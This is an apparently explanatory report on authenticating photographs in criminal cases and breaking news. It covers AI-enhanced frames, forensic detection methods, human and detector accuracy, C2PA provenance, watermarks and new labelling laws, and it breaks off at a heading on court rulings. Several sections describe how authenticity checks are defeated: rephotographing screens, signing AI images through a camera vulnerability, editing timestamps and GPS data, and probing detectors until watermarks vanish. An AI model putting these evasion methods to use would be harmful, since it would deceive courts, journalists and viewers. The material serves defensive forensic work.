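Resch argues that the test material must resemble the case images in lighting, resolution and motion blur. It should also include number plates that nobody could read, to measure how often the tool invents a reading. For faces, a US Justice Department report from December 2024 calls for an assessment of demographic bias. The laboratory must fix the model's version, settings and prompt, and repeat the tests when any of them changes. It also needs a rule for choosing among outputs, because an examiner who makes ten pictures and keeps the one that fits the suspect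 has a much higher error rate than the tool. Resch advises defence lawyers to ask whether the expert made several attempts and why the expert chose this one.

A program built only to read license plates could plausibly meet these standards, but a public chatbot probably could not, because its owner can replace the model without notice and every user words the request differently.

### The argument over validated tools

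The case for allowing validated tools is stronger than the failures during manhunts suggest. In the 2026 plate competition, the best AI programs read most of the distant plates completely. Jurors shown only a blurred frame will guess at what it shows, with an unknown error rate. An examiner reading the frame by eye may have no measured error rate either. A ban also does not always protect defendants. In Puloka, the defence wanted to use the enhanced video. Feigenson and Carney's *Generative AI as Courtroom Evidence* describes an expert who uses AI both to enhance footage and to synchronise it across dozens of cameras. Synchronisation seems easier to accept, because anyone can check it against the recordings.

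Ronin4n6 Labs' *New White Paper* (2026) concludes that evidence affected by machine learning doesn't currently meet the scientific or legal expectations for forensic use. That conclusion is about existing tools, and better testing might change it. Brandon Garrett and Cynthia Rudin, whom Resch cites, make a more lasting objection, that when someone's liberty is at stake, only systems people can inspect and interpret are acceptable. If a tool has an error rate of 2%, a jury knows how often it fails on average but can't tell from the sharp picture whether this licence plate is one of the failures.

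A laboratory could avoid part of that problem by using the model to read the plate instead of redrawing it. The report would show the blurred frame with a list of possible characters and their probabilities, such as 8 at 60% and B at 35%. The laboratory would also need to validate those percentages, since even the winning entry in the plate competition had only slightly higher confidence scores for correct readings than for wrong ones.

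## Detecting altered images by eye and by software

If the woman's video has disappeared and only a stranger's sharp still of the van remains, with no signed record of where it came from, an examiner has to look for traces of alteration in the picture, in its file, or on a phone. SWGDE's image guidance calls for studying both the scene and the file. Under it, an examiner who finds an alteration can conclude that the image isn't authentic, but one who finds nothing can conclude at most that manipulation is unlikely.

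### Traces in the file

Finding the source image is still the best method, because subtracting it from the suspect copy shows what changed and where. If the two differ by two or three brightness levels almost everywhere but by sixty around the number plate, compression probably caused the small differences and a program probably redrew the plate. The source must itself be unaltered, and the comparison can't reveal detail that the phone's software generated before saving the file.

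If an image's source is unknown, an examiner can start with its metadata and file structure. Phones and editing programs arrange the parts of a file differently, so an image with a phone's metadata but an editing program's file structure needs an explanation. Some files also contain a small preview image, which may still show the scene as it was before an edit. These checks are quick, but taking a screenshot or uploading the image to social media usually destroys the information they rely on. The absence of an editing tag does not prove that an image is unedited.

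Compression traces can show that part of a picture was altered. JPEG compression processes a picture in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and leaves faint edges between them. SWGDE gives an example in which most of the submitted pictures show no such blocks, but a large part of one picture does. In that part, the light also comes from another direction, the subject is the wrong size for its surroundings, and the depth of field doesn't match, so the analyst concludes that someone manipulated the picture. This method works only if the altered part has a different history from the rest. Heavy recompression can hide the difference, and there is no such difference when a chatbot generates a whole new picture.

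### Sensor noise

Every image sensor has tiny manufacturing flaws that make some pixels read slightly high and others slightly low. This pattern, called photo-response non-uniformity or PRNU, stays the same from picture to picture, so examiners use it as a camera's fingerprint. They take several pictures from the camera, smooth each one to get an estimate D of the clean scene, and subtract it to leave a residue R. For each pixel they then combine the pictures:

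K = Σ(R × D) / Σ(D²)

Suppose a pixel reads 1% too high. Its residue is 1 when the scene's brightness at that pixel is 100, and 2 when the brightness is 200. The formula gives (100 + 400) / (10,000 + 40,000) = 0.01, the pixel's 1% error. Real residues also contain random noise, so examiners need many pictures.

To test whether a camera took a questioned picture, examiners measure how strongly the picture's residue correlates with the camera's fingerprint when the two are aligned. They square that correlation and divide it by the average squared correlation when the two are misaligned. A high score suggests that the camera took the picture. According to *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (2025), a threshold of 60 gave one false match in 100,000 and caught 97.6% of true matches.

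That threshold no longer works on many phones, because their software adds patterns that every phone of the same model shares. Apple's portrait mode is one cause, and *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) describes another in several Galaxy models. Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, tested 30 recent phones from Apple, Google and Samsung. On iPhone 17 Pro Max phones running iOS 26.1, they had to raise the threshold to 1,527 to keep false matches to 5%, and the test then found only 11.2% of true matches.

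They improved this to 93.8% by subtracting the picture's average score against other phones of the same model and software version. So the individual fingerprint still seems to be detectable under the shared pattern. But the correction assumes that the right phone is among the candidates, and the researchers had at most six phones for each comparison. A 5% false-match rate is also far too high for a criminal case. They excluded pictures taken with digital zoom, which people filming a shooting from a distance are likely to use.

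This matters for another of SWGDE's worked examples, in which police seize two phones and an analyst uses sensor noise to decide that one of them took the questioned images. If both phones were the same recent model, the analyst could easily pick the wrong one. Cropping, resizing and strong compression can instead hide a true match by weakening the noise pattern.

### Light, scale and anatomy

Shadows provide another check. In a picture lit by the sun or a single lamp, a straight line from a point on a shadow through the matching point on the object leads towards the light. All such lines must therefore either meet at one point, which may lie far outside the frame, or run parallel. If a pasted figure's lines meet somewhere else, the figure was lit from a different place. The test needs clear shadows, so it would be useless on a photo of a van at dusk. It also can't detect a change that doesn't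 affect the light, such as an altered character on a number plate.

SWGDE advises examiners checking images of people to look at places that are difficult for artists and software to get right, such as skin touching skin, fine hair, veins and creases. It warns that darkening a picture can hide flaws in these places. It also tells examiners to ask whether a suspected forger had the skill, time and software to make the change. These questions are much less useful now that anyone can make a complex alteration by typing a sentence.

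### The source device and photographs of screens

An examiner who has the phone can look for the first saved copy, the pictures taken just before and after it, and any editing app that holds the same image. The examiner can also take test pictures for the sensor-noise comparison, though in SWGDE's example the analyst gets permission first because taking pictures changes the data on the phone. Police often don't examine the phone, because witnesses can now send files to an agency through a website. Forensic Magazine points out that this saves officers a trip to collect the file, but the phone then goes unexamined unless someone later asks for it.

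A forger can defeat several of these methods at once by displaying the altered picture on a screen and photographing it. The new file is a genuine camera file with its own metadata, but it shows an altered picture.

| Method | What it needs | Result if the picture is a photograph of a screen |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the source | An unaltered source | Still works, after correcting for the angle |
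| Metadata and file structure | A file that no platform has rewritten | Genuine data from the second camera |
| Compression traces | Parts with different histories | New compression may cover the old traces |
| Sensor noise | The camera, or many pictures from it | Matches the second camera |
| Light and geometry | Clear shadows or known sizes | Mostly survives, because straight lines stay straight |
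| Trained classifier | Similar examples in its training | Often less accurate |
| Source device | The phone, soon enough | A genuine file on a genuine phone |

*Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) lists the marks left by photographing a screen as moiré (the rippling pattern that two fine grids make together), softened edges and uneven brightness. The paper's program recognised photographs of screens with 98.89% accuracy on the paper's own test set but did less well on sharp pictures of modern OLED displays. A positive result shows only that someone photographed a screen, which people also do for innocent reasons.

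### How well people do

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes from several studies that people often do no better than chance at spotting deepfakes, but the results depend heavily on which pictures researchers choose. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, showed 1,664 people real portraits and portraits generated by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. On average, they got 85.2% right. Among people using phones, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, chose difficult pictures, and 165 users got 54% right.

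*Can You Trust What You See?* used pictures closer to legal evidence, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Its 136 participants had no forensic training and judged 64.8% of the pictures correctly. They caught 48.5% of the fakes from Gemini 3 Pro Image and 51.0% of those from Flux 2 Max, about the same as guessing. They also rejected 35.8% of the genuine photographs, including 51.3% of the genuine receipts. They were more accurate when they were most confident, and were correct about 82% of the time when they gave the highest confidence rating.

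In *The Authentication Illusion*, Wang, Cerrone and Sevier (2026) asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, participants did modestly but significantly worse than chance. They scored at chance on images and audio and below chance on video and text, and legal training gave no advantage. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, as participants were most confident about the medium they judged worst.

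Participants in that study tended to accept fake images and audio but to dismiss genuine video and text. Dismissing genuine video is alarming because bystander video is often the best evidence of a shooting. However, the study used 28 items across four media, with only a few of each kind, so a handful of unusual clips could push a score below chance. The finding that lawyers and judges have no special ability to spot fakes is probably more reliable than the exact scores.

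All of these experiments asked people whether an item was real or artificial, which strongly hinted that some were fake. Someone scrolling through a feed during a manhunt gets no such hint. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) suggests, based on a Reddit forum where users judge pictures together, that groups may do better than individuals. This is perhaps because one member can recognise the place or find the original.

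### Classifiers on material from real feeds

A classifier is a program that learns to separate AI images from photographs by training on labelled examples of both. Researchers often report its AUC, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine image. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected videos, audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. Three open-source image detectors had AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on the older test sets their developers had used, but only 0.52 to 0.56 on the new images. The best commercial image detector was right 82% of the time and missed 29% of the fakes. The researchers kept only images with realistic faces, so these figures are weak evidence of how well detectors work on pictures of vans or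 seized drugs.

Newer tests give similar results. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) ran six detectors on about 21,700 images that users of X had annotated in Community Notes, half of them AI-generated and half genuine pictures with misleading captions. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 70%, and the detectors wrongly flagged between 15% and 31% of the genuine pictures. The detectors were worse at catching newer fakes. RINE, a specialised program, caught 74.7% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39.3% of those from late 2025. False alarms stayed roughly level, so the detectors were not simply flagging fewer images of all kinds.

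Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, gathered 600 AI-made or AI-edited images from news reports, fact-checks and related posts, together with 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They tested 24 detectors:

| Type of detector | AI images caught | Genuine photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten specialised image classifiers | 27.6% | 11.6% |
| Six language models adapted for forensics | 38.7% | 17.8% |
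| Eight general-purpose AI models | 51.9% | 5.6% |
| Best single model, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% |

The general-purpose models did best partly because they used information around the picture. On 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim, the share of fakes they detected fell by about 45 percentage points. Another model, Kimi K3, flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the wildfire. That is a good reason to doubt the picture, but there is no settled account of events in the first hours of a crisis.

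The true figures could be better or worse than these. Some models may have seen the fakes during training, which would inflate their scores. The collection also includes only fakes that had already been exposed, so it leaves out any that have fooled everyone.

Running several detectors helps less than one might expect. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, four AI models tended to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them added little. Human mistakes were largely unrelated to the models', which is a better reason to use people and models together. Treating an image as fake if either of two detectors flags it also combines their false alarms. When Yu and colleagues paired image classifiers with general-purpose models, this rule beat the general-purpose model alone in only 35 of 80 pairs.

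### Pictures that are only partly altered

Most of these tests classify an image as real or fake, a distinction that poorly fits a sharpened photograph of a real event. Yu and colleagues tested detectors on 20 edited images and their originals. For 17 of the 20 pairs, most detectors accepted both versions as real. In one case, reported by Dazhong News, someone submitted a photograph as proof that a fire hazard was gone, but two parked vehicles had been edited out of it. None of the 24 detectors could tell the edited version from the original.

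Many detectors may respond mainly to a faint trace that an AI editor leaves over the whole picture, rather than to the part that changed. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) tested this by restoring the original pixels everywhere outside the edited area. The altered object stayed in the picture, but one detector's accuracy dropped from 94.2% to 55.4%. Such a detector could also flag a harmless clean-up as strongly as a forged number plate, since both would carry the same trace.

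Different editing tools also leave different traces. In *Seeing the Edit* (2026), a detector trained on edits from Google's Nano Banana reached an AUC of 84.6% on edits from its successor, Nano Banana Pro, but only 50.4% to 65.1% on edits from 17 other editors. An examiner usually doesn't know which tool someone used, so a "no alteration found" result may just mean that the detector wasn't trained on similar edits.

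Other programs try to mark the altered area, which is closer to what an investigator wants to know. *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (2026) compared nine of them on edits that looked plausible and edits that looked odd. On small changes to everyday photographs, ObjectFormer scored 0.23 for the odd edits and 0.12 for the plausible ones, where 1 is a perfect outline. Some programs did no worse on plausible edits, but their scores were low for both kinds. When an AI tool fills in a number plate, the edit is both small and plausible.

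### What a flag is worth

If altered images are rare, even a good detector's warnings can be mostly false. If a newsroom checks 1,000 images, 20 of them altered, with a detector that is right 90% of the time on both altered and unaltered images, the detector will on average flag 18 altered images and 98 unaltered ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 18 | 2 | 20 |
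| Genuine | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flags are correct, or about 16%. The general formula is

share of flags that are correct = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

where p is the share of images that are altered, H is the share of altered images that the detector catches and F is the share of genuine images that it wrongly flags. With 500 altered images out of 1,000, the same detector would be right in 90% of its flags. The clean results are less impressive than they look. Of the unflagged images, 99.8% are genuine, but 98% of the pile was genuine before anyone ran the detector.

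This is why a vendor's precision figure, the share of flags that were correct in a test, doesn't apply in a newsroom. The best commercial image detector in Deepfake-Eval-2024 had 99% precision, but roughly 63% of the images in that collection were fake. With the same error rates on the newsroom's 1,000 images, about 45% to 70% of its flags would be correct.

### What "86% fake" means

Many detectors give a score such as "86% fake". This means that, by the detector's measure, the image resembles the AI images in its training data more than the photographs, and does so more strongly than an image scored at 60%. It doesn't mean that 86% of the picture is artificial, or that AI changed the part that matters to the case.

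A detector score of 86% means there is an 86% chance that the image is fake only if about 86 of every 100 images with that score are fake. Someone would have to check this on images like the one in question, and detectors often fail such checks. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, the AI models were right less often when they reported higher confidence. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that the newest models were more accurate than people but worse at judging their own reliability.

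If a developer has done the check properly on a collection that was half fake, a score of 86% means odds of 86 to 14, or about 6 to 1, that the image is fake. In the newsroom's pile, the odds before the test were 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1 to 8, or a probability of 11%. Other evidence, such as an uploader's history of posting fakes, can raise the starting odds, but the detector's score doesn't reflect it unless someone includes it.

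SWGDE tells examiners not to report numerical probabilities without a proper scientific foundation, and a raw detector score rarely has one. Forensic Focus' *Deepfake Forensics* recommends a written assessment of what the examiner can observe, what cannot be confirmed and which parts of the image to treat with caution. An assessment of the stranger's still of the van might say that the shadows are consistent with a single street lamp, that the characters on the plate are much sharper than the bodywork around them, and that nobody should use the picture to identify the vehicle.

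## C2PA and other records of an image's origin

Examiners have to search for traces of alteration because most pictures reach them without a trustworthy history. C2PA is an open technical standard for attaching that history to a file when someone makes or edits it. It is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Its records are known publicly as Content Credentials. Unlike ordinary metadata, a C2PA record carries a digital signature, which stops matching if someone changes the record.

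### What a manifest contains

The record attached to a file is called a manifest. In version 2.3 of the technical specification, C2PA (2026) divides a manifest into assertions, a claim and a claim signature. Version 2.4 followed in April 2026, and a white paper based on it, C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026), describes the same parts.

An assertion is one statement about the file. A camera might write assertions with its model, the time, a GPS position and a thumbnail of the picture. Editing programs add assertions that name the software and list actions, such as opening or enhancing a picture. An action can also include a source type, which can indicate that an AI model made the whole picture or that a generative model augmented, corrected or enhanced an existing one.

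One assertion, the hard binding, ties the manifest to the file with a hash, so even re-saving the picture as a JPEG breaks the match. The hash has to skip some of the file's bytes, called the exclusion range, because a manifest inside the file can't contain a hash of itself.

The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each, and the signer signs the claim. If a forger repaints a number plate in a signed photograph, the file no longer matches the hash in the hard binding. If he replaces that hash with a new one, that assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim, and if he updates the claim to match, the signature fails.

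### What the signature proves

A signer has two linked keys, a private one for signing and a public one that lets other people check the signature. C2PA allows several signature methods, of which RSA is the easiest to show with small numbers. Suppose the claim's hash is 4, the private key is 7, and the public key is 3 together with the number 33. The signer raises the hash to the power of the private key and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

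4⁷ mod 33 = 16

The signature is 16. Anyone can check it with the public key:

16³ mod 33 = 4

The result equals the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone alters the claim and its hash becomes 5, the signature still gives 4 and the check fails. They would need the private key to sign the altered claim, which is easy to work out here because 33 is 3 times 11. C2PA requires RSA numbers of at least 2,048 bits, which is more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor numbers that large. In real signatures, the hash is also scrambled with extra data before signing.

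A successful signature check shows only that the holder of a certain private key signed the claim. To link the key to a name, the manifest includes a certificate, in which a certificate authority states that the public key belongs to a particular company or product. A validator, the software that checks manifests, looks for that authority on the C2PA Trust List. Any organisation can join the list if it runs an authority that meets the coalition's requirements (C2PA, 2025). Under the specification, a manifest is "valid" if the hashes and signature check out, and "trusted" only if the signer's certificate also leads back to a listed authority. A second list covers time-stamping authorities, which confirm that a signature existed by a certain time, so that people can still check it after the certificate expires.

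A valid signature shows who signed which statements about which file, but not that the scene was real. A signing camera produces a valid record when pointed at actors, or at a screen if it cannot detect the screen. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) calls C2PA "declarative" because the signature protects the statements without certifying that they are true. Young and colleagues add that trust in a picture depends on trust in its signer, who may have added the record long after the picture was taken. If a photo agency had signed the invented SalamPix street scene from Tehran, the signature would have been valid.

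### One photograph, from camera to feed

Suppose a press photographer across the road from the burning shop takes a still of the van with a camera that signs its files. A viewer who receives that file can check whether a listed authority vouches for the camera's key and whether the photograph has changed since the camera signed it. The viewer can also read the recorded time and the camera model.

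The photographer then crops the picture. The editing program keeps the camera's manifest and adds a second one, which lists the earlier version as an ingredient, C2PA's word for a file that went into making another. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends writing a manifest at significant moments, such as export, so one manifest may cover dozens of edits. The viewer can check only the newest manifest's hash against the cropped file. The camera's hash describes the uncropped file, which the viewer doesn't have, so the viewer relies on the editing program having checked it. The thumbnail in the camera's manifest may show what the crop removed, which can help an investigator but can also expose a witness the photographer meant to cut out. A later editor can redact the thumbnail, but the new manifest must declare the redaction.

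Next, someone asks an AI tool to sharpen the plate. A tool that supports C2PA adds a third manifest, which records the tool's name, the time and an "enhanced" action. Under the white paper's guidance, the tool can also mark the region it changed and store the user's prompt as an ingredient. Such a record would have given the fact-checkers who examined the sharpened frame of Alex Pretti nearly everything they needed.

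The white paper's example of AI enhancement uses the source type for images made entirely by AI, although its table has a separate type for enhanced ones. If an app showed only that source type, viewers could mistake a sharpened photograph of a real van for an invented scene. The extra details are also optional, and a tool that doesn't support C2PA won't record its own work at all.

Finally, someone posts the picture, and the platform recompresses it and strips the metadata, including all three manifests. C2PA acknowledges in its security guidance that the standard offers no protection against complete removal of manifests.

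| Stage | Manifests | What a viewer can verify | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera file | 1 | The device's certificate, and that the file is unchanged | Whether someone staged the scene |
| After the crop | 2 | Which program exported it, and the link to the camera | Edits that nobody recorded |
| After AI enhancement | 3 | Which tool sharpened the plate | The real plate number |
| After the upload | 0 | Nothing from the file's records | The picture's whole history |

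### Watermarks and fingerprints

An invisible watermark is a faint signal in the pixels themselves, so it can survive when a platform deletes the metadata. A simple one works like this. A program adds 1 to the brightness of half the pixels, chosen by a secret pattern, and subtracts 1 from the rest. To detect the mark, another program multiplies each pixel's brightness by +1 or −1 according to the pattern and adds up the results. The picture's own light and dark areas mostly cancel out, while the watermark contributes a little at every pixel. The strength of the signal compared with chance is roughly

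z = a√N / σ

where a is the size of the change, N the number of pixels and σ the typical variation in brightness. For a million pixels with a = 1 and σ = 20, z is 50, which is far beyond chance. A crop that keeps only a hundredth of the picture still gives 5, provided the detector can work out which part of the pattern it has.

Google's SynthID, introduced in 2023, uses trained neural networks instead of a fixed pattern, but it also spreads its signal across the picture. AI editing threatens any such mark because the editor may redraw every pixel. If only a fiftieth of the signal remains, z in the example falls to 1, which is too low to distinguish the mark from chance. A picture may therefore be AI-made or AI-altered even if a detector finds no mark. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) proposes treating AI edits as a "stress test" for watermarks and telling users how a mark can fail.

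A watermark can also carry an identifier that leads to a copy of the manifest stored online. Jia and colleagues see this as the best way to use the two together, because a manifest holds much more detail than a watermark but is much easier to lose. Young and colleagues recommend the same combination, but warn against giving the public unlimited access to a watermark detector, because an attacker could keep changing a picture and testing it until the detector no longer finds the watermark.

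A fingerprint is a short code computed from how a picture looks, so it needs no mark in the picture. Unlike an ordinary hash, it changes little when the picture changes little. One method shrinks the picture to a grid of 9 by 8 grey squares and records which is brighter in each pair of neighbours in a row, which gives 64 bits. A recompressed copy might differ from the original in two or three bits, and an unrelated picture in about 32. Someone who has stored the fingerprints of signed photographs can search for the closest match to a picture and retrieve the matching photograph's manifest.

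An altered copy can match too. The van's plate fills a tiny part of the picture, so redrawing it may not change a single bit of the fingerprint, and the search would then return the photographer's genuine record for a picture with an invented plate. An investigator should use the match to find the original photograph and compare it with the copy. Young and colleagues likewise recommend fingerprints for manual forensic work, not automatic verdicts.

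Records can also contradict each other. For example, a manifest may describe ordinary human edits while the pixels carry an AI watermark. Jia and colleagues consider such a conflict a concrete reason to investigate.

### Capture apps and signing cameras

Human rights groups began securing pictures at the moment of capture before C2PA existed. The International Bar Association launched the app eyeWitness to Atrocities in 2015. It records the time, the location and nearby phone masts and wifi networks, hashes the file, and sends an encrypted copy to a store that logs everyone who handles it, so the chain of custody starts at the phone. In 2018 a military court in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, convicted two militia commanders of crimes against humanity. The evidence included photographs taken with the app.

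Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, describes a parallel effort by the human rights group WITNESS and the Guardian Project, a group of software developers. People were dismissing genuine footage from Syria as fake, so the two groups built the tool now called ProofMode and asked phone makers to put something similar into every camera.

A dedicated app mainly helps people who expect to film something. A bystander at a shooting opens the phone's ordinary camera, so for breaking news it matters most whether that camera signs its files. Google's Pixel camera attaches Content Credentials. In September 2026, Apple announced the iPhone 18 Pro with its own system, Reference Image, which works outside C2PA.

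According to Gregory, each iPhone sensor creates its own key in the factory and signs the raw data before any software touches it. The phone's security chip countersigns settings such as zoom and exposure, and the system records the earliest and latest times at which the photograph could have been taken. If the owner later wants proof, the phone sends this "digital negative" to Apple's servers, which check the signatures, do only the processing needed to make a viewable picture, and sign the result, called a Reference Image. The owner can compare it with the normal photograph, which would expose a number plate that the phone's zoom software had invented. But the owner has to switch on the mode beforehand, and the camera restarts to enter it, so few people caught in a shooting will have used it.

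Photographing a screen is still the obvious way to fool a signing camera. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a 3D check that can tell a real subject from a flat image on a display. Apple runs a private AI model on the sensor data to catch fraud, but Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the model checks for photographs of screens. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that software developers raised the same doubt.

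### Valid signatures on false pictures

Nikon added C2PA to its Z6 III camera in late August 2025. Within about a week, a photographer known as Horshack showed that the camera could sign a combined picture that included a file from a camera without C2PA, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025). Horshack then obtained a valid signature on an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image. Nikon suspended its authenticity service, and Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reproduces the notice. Nikon later promised to revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

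PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the suspension only stopped new users from installing certificates. Existing users could keep signing pictures if they didn't connect their cameras to Nikon's cloud. Revoking a certificate helps only if the software that validates images checks for revocation. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a security analysis by Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, found that the validator Adobe Inspect still reported a signed AI image as valid months after the revocation. Another validator, Verifieddit, reported the same file as invalid. Neither validator's report showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

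The C2PA specification makes it optional to check whether a certificate has been revoked, partly for privacy, because an online query reveals to the certificate authority which certificate someone is checking. Golaszewski and colleagues want validators to download a full list of revoked certificates instead, which would reveal less. C2PA forbids such lists because it considers them large and slow to fetch. Slow downloads are a weak objection for a newsroom or a court, though they matter for an app that checks every picture in a feed.

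The same researchers also replaced the timestamp on a signed file without breaking the signature, and changed the GPS position in a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro, which keeps its location data in the exclusion range. In breaking news, a false position could make a real explosion appear to have happened in another city. A signed picture from Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. C2PA adopted some of the team's suggestions in version 2.3 but none of the remaining ones in 2.4. In August 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presented an AI-generated image with a valid signature from Google's Pixel camera app, which holds the highest security rating that C2PA defines.

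Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. That seems right when a signature is the only evidence and someone has a motive to forge it. It applies less to the sharpened pictures of the Kirk suspect and of Pretti, because most of the people who made them weren't trying to forge a camera's signature. Accurate records from the AI tools would have exposed those edits if the records had reached viewers.

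### Who uses it, and what viewers see

C2PA counts about 6,000 members and affiliates, but this doesn't measure how many pictures carry credentials. Canon (2026) introduced a signing system for news organisations in May, initially in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, for two professional models. Sony has opened its system to individual photographers with a paid licence, according to Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. As of December 2026, Sony's system covers only still pictures, whereas the bystander evidence of Pretti's killing was video. The C2PA standard supports video, including live streams since version 2.3.

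AI companies have moved faster because they control their tools' output. According to the website AI Productivity, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it was expanding its use of Content Credentials and SynthID and releasing a public tool for checking files.

Journalists have repeatedly tested whether social media platforms pass these records on to viewers. When The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video to eight large platforms, only YouTube added a warning, and it put the warning inside the description, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools:

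| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About half |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

All five platforms had promised to label synthetic content. The conditions were also probably favourable, because the journalist made the files and posted them directly. A picture that several people had shared as screenshots would have lost its manifest before it reached the platform.

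Viewers can check a suspicious picture with the AI companies' own detectors, but the companies have been slow to provide them. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports 243 tests. Seven providers appeared to have no public detector, and only one of the others had a tool that recognised every test image from its own company's generator. According to the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, TikTok warns that its detector can miss content with missing metadata or a degraded watermark. Each company's tool mostly covers its own products, so someone with a picture of unknown origin may need to try several.

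### What the law requires in December 2026

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers, who supply AI systems, must mark AI-generated or manipulated images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. Deployers, who use the systems, must disclose deepfakes. According to Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, these rules apply from 2 August 2026.

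The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that the EU published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), gave older AI systems more time to start marking their output. Systems that reached the market from 2 August had to do so immediately, while those already on sale had a grace period until 2 December, which has now ended (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

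The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the stranger who sharpens the van's plate at home doesn't have to label the image, although the tool's provider has to mark the file. A broadcaster that edits a picture with AI has to disclose the edit if the result is a deepfake, but it may not have to if it only airs somebody else's picture, because it hasn't used the AI system. Article 50 also exempts uses that the law authorises for investigating crime, which may cover a police force that sharpens a suspect's face.

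California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026 to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that their systems create or alter, offer users a visible label, and supply a free tool for checking whether their system made a file. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation. A 2025 amendment extends the law on 1 January 2027 to large platforms, which will have to tell users when a file has provenance data and may not knowingly strip that data where keeping it is technically feasible. Cameras and phones first produced for sale from 2028 must give users the option to record provenance data in each file.

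The duty on platforms not to strip metadata could matter most for breaking news, because platforms stripped the photographer's three manifests. It won't help with screenshots, which never contain the original image's metadata.

### Two objections

A record of the time, place and device could help the authorities find someone who filmed soldiers or police. Some design choices reduce this risk. Apple collects no location for a Reference Image and puts the same signature on every one, so the public signature doesn't identify a phone. C2PA lets editors redact assertions, and the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes how the coalition moved the identification of named people out of its core specification. These protections still depend on whoever runs the system. Developers quoted by InfoQ objected that Apple's promise of anonymity relies on Apple's own cloud.

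Removing the location also removes much of the information that would help a court. A safer arrangement is to publish a copy without the sensitive details and leave the full record with a lawyer or an organisation such as the one behind eyeWitness, though the witness has to trust whoever keeps it. A party could then use the full record at trial, for instance to answer a challenge under draft Rule 901(c), the proposed American rule on suspected AI fakes.

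The other objection is that people will start to suspect every picture without a record. Young and colleagues worry about this and ask for research into how apps should display missing credentials. Jia and colleagues argue that a missing record doesn't settle where a picture came from. Whether viewers should infer anything from a missing record depends on how common the records are.

Suppose 99% of fakes and 95% of genuine photographs lack a camera's signature. A missing signature then multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04, so a viewer who thought the picture 50% likely to be fake should raise that estimate to 51%. If only 10% of genuine photographs lacked a signature, the odds would rise by a factor of 9.9, and the same viewer should raise the estimate to 91%.

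Suspecting an image because it has no origin record is nearly baseless while few cameras sign their images, and becomes more reasonable as more of them do. That suspicion would then harm people with older phones, those who removed their records for safety, and everyone whose footage predates the technology. On platforms that strip metadata, genuine and fake images both lack records, so a missing record doesn't help viewers tell them apart, however many cameras sign.

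## Court rulings on AI-enhanced and openly AI-made exhibits

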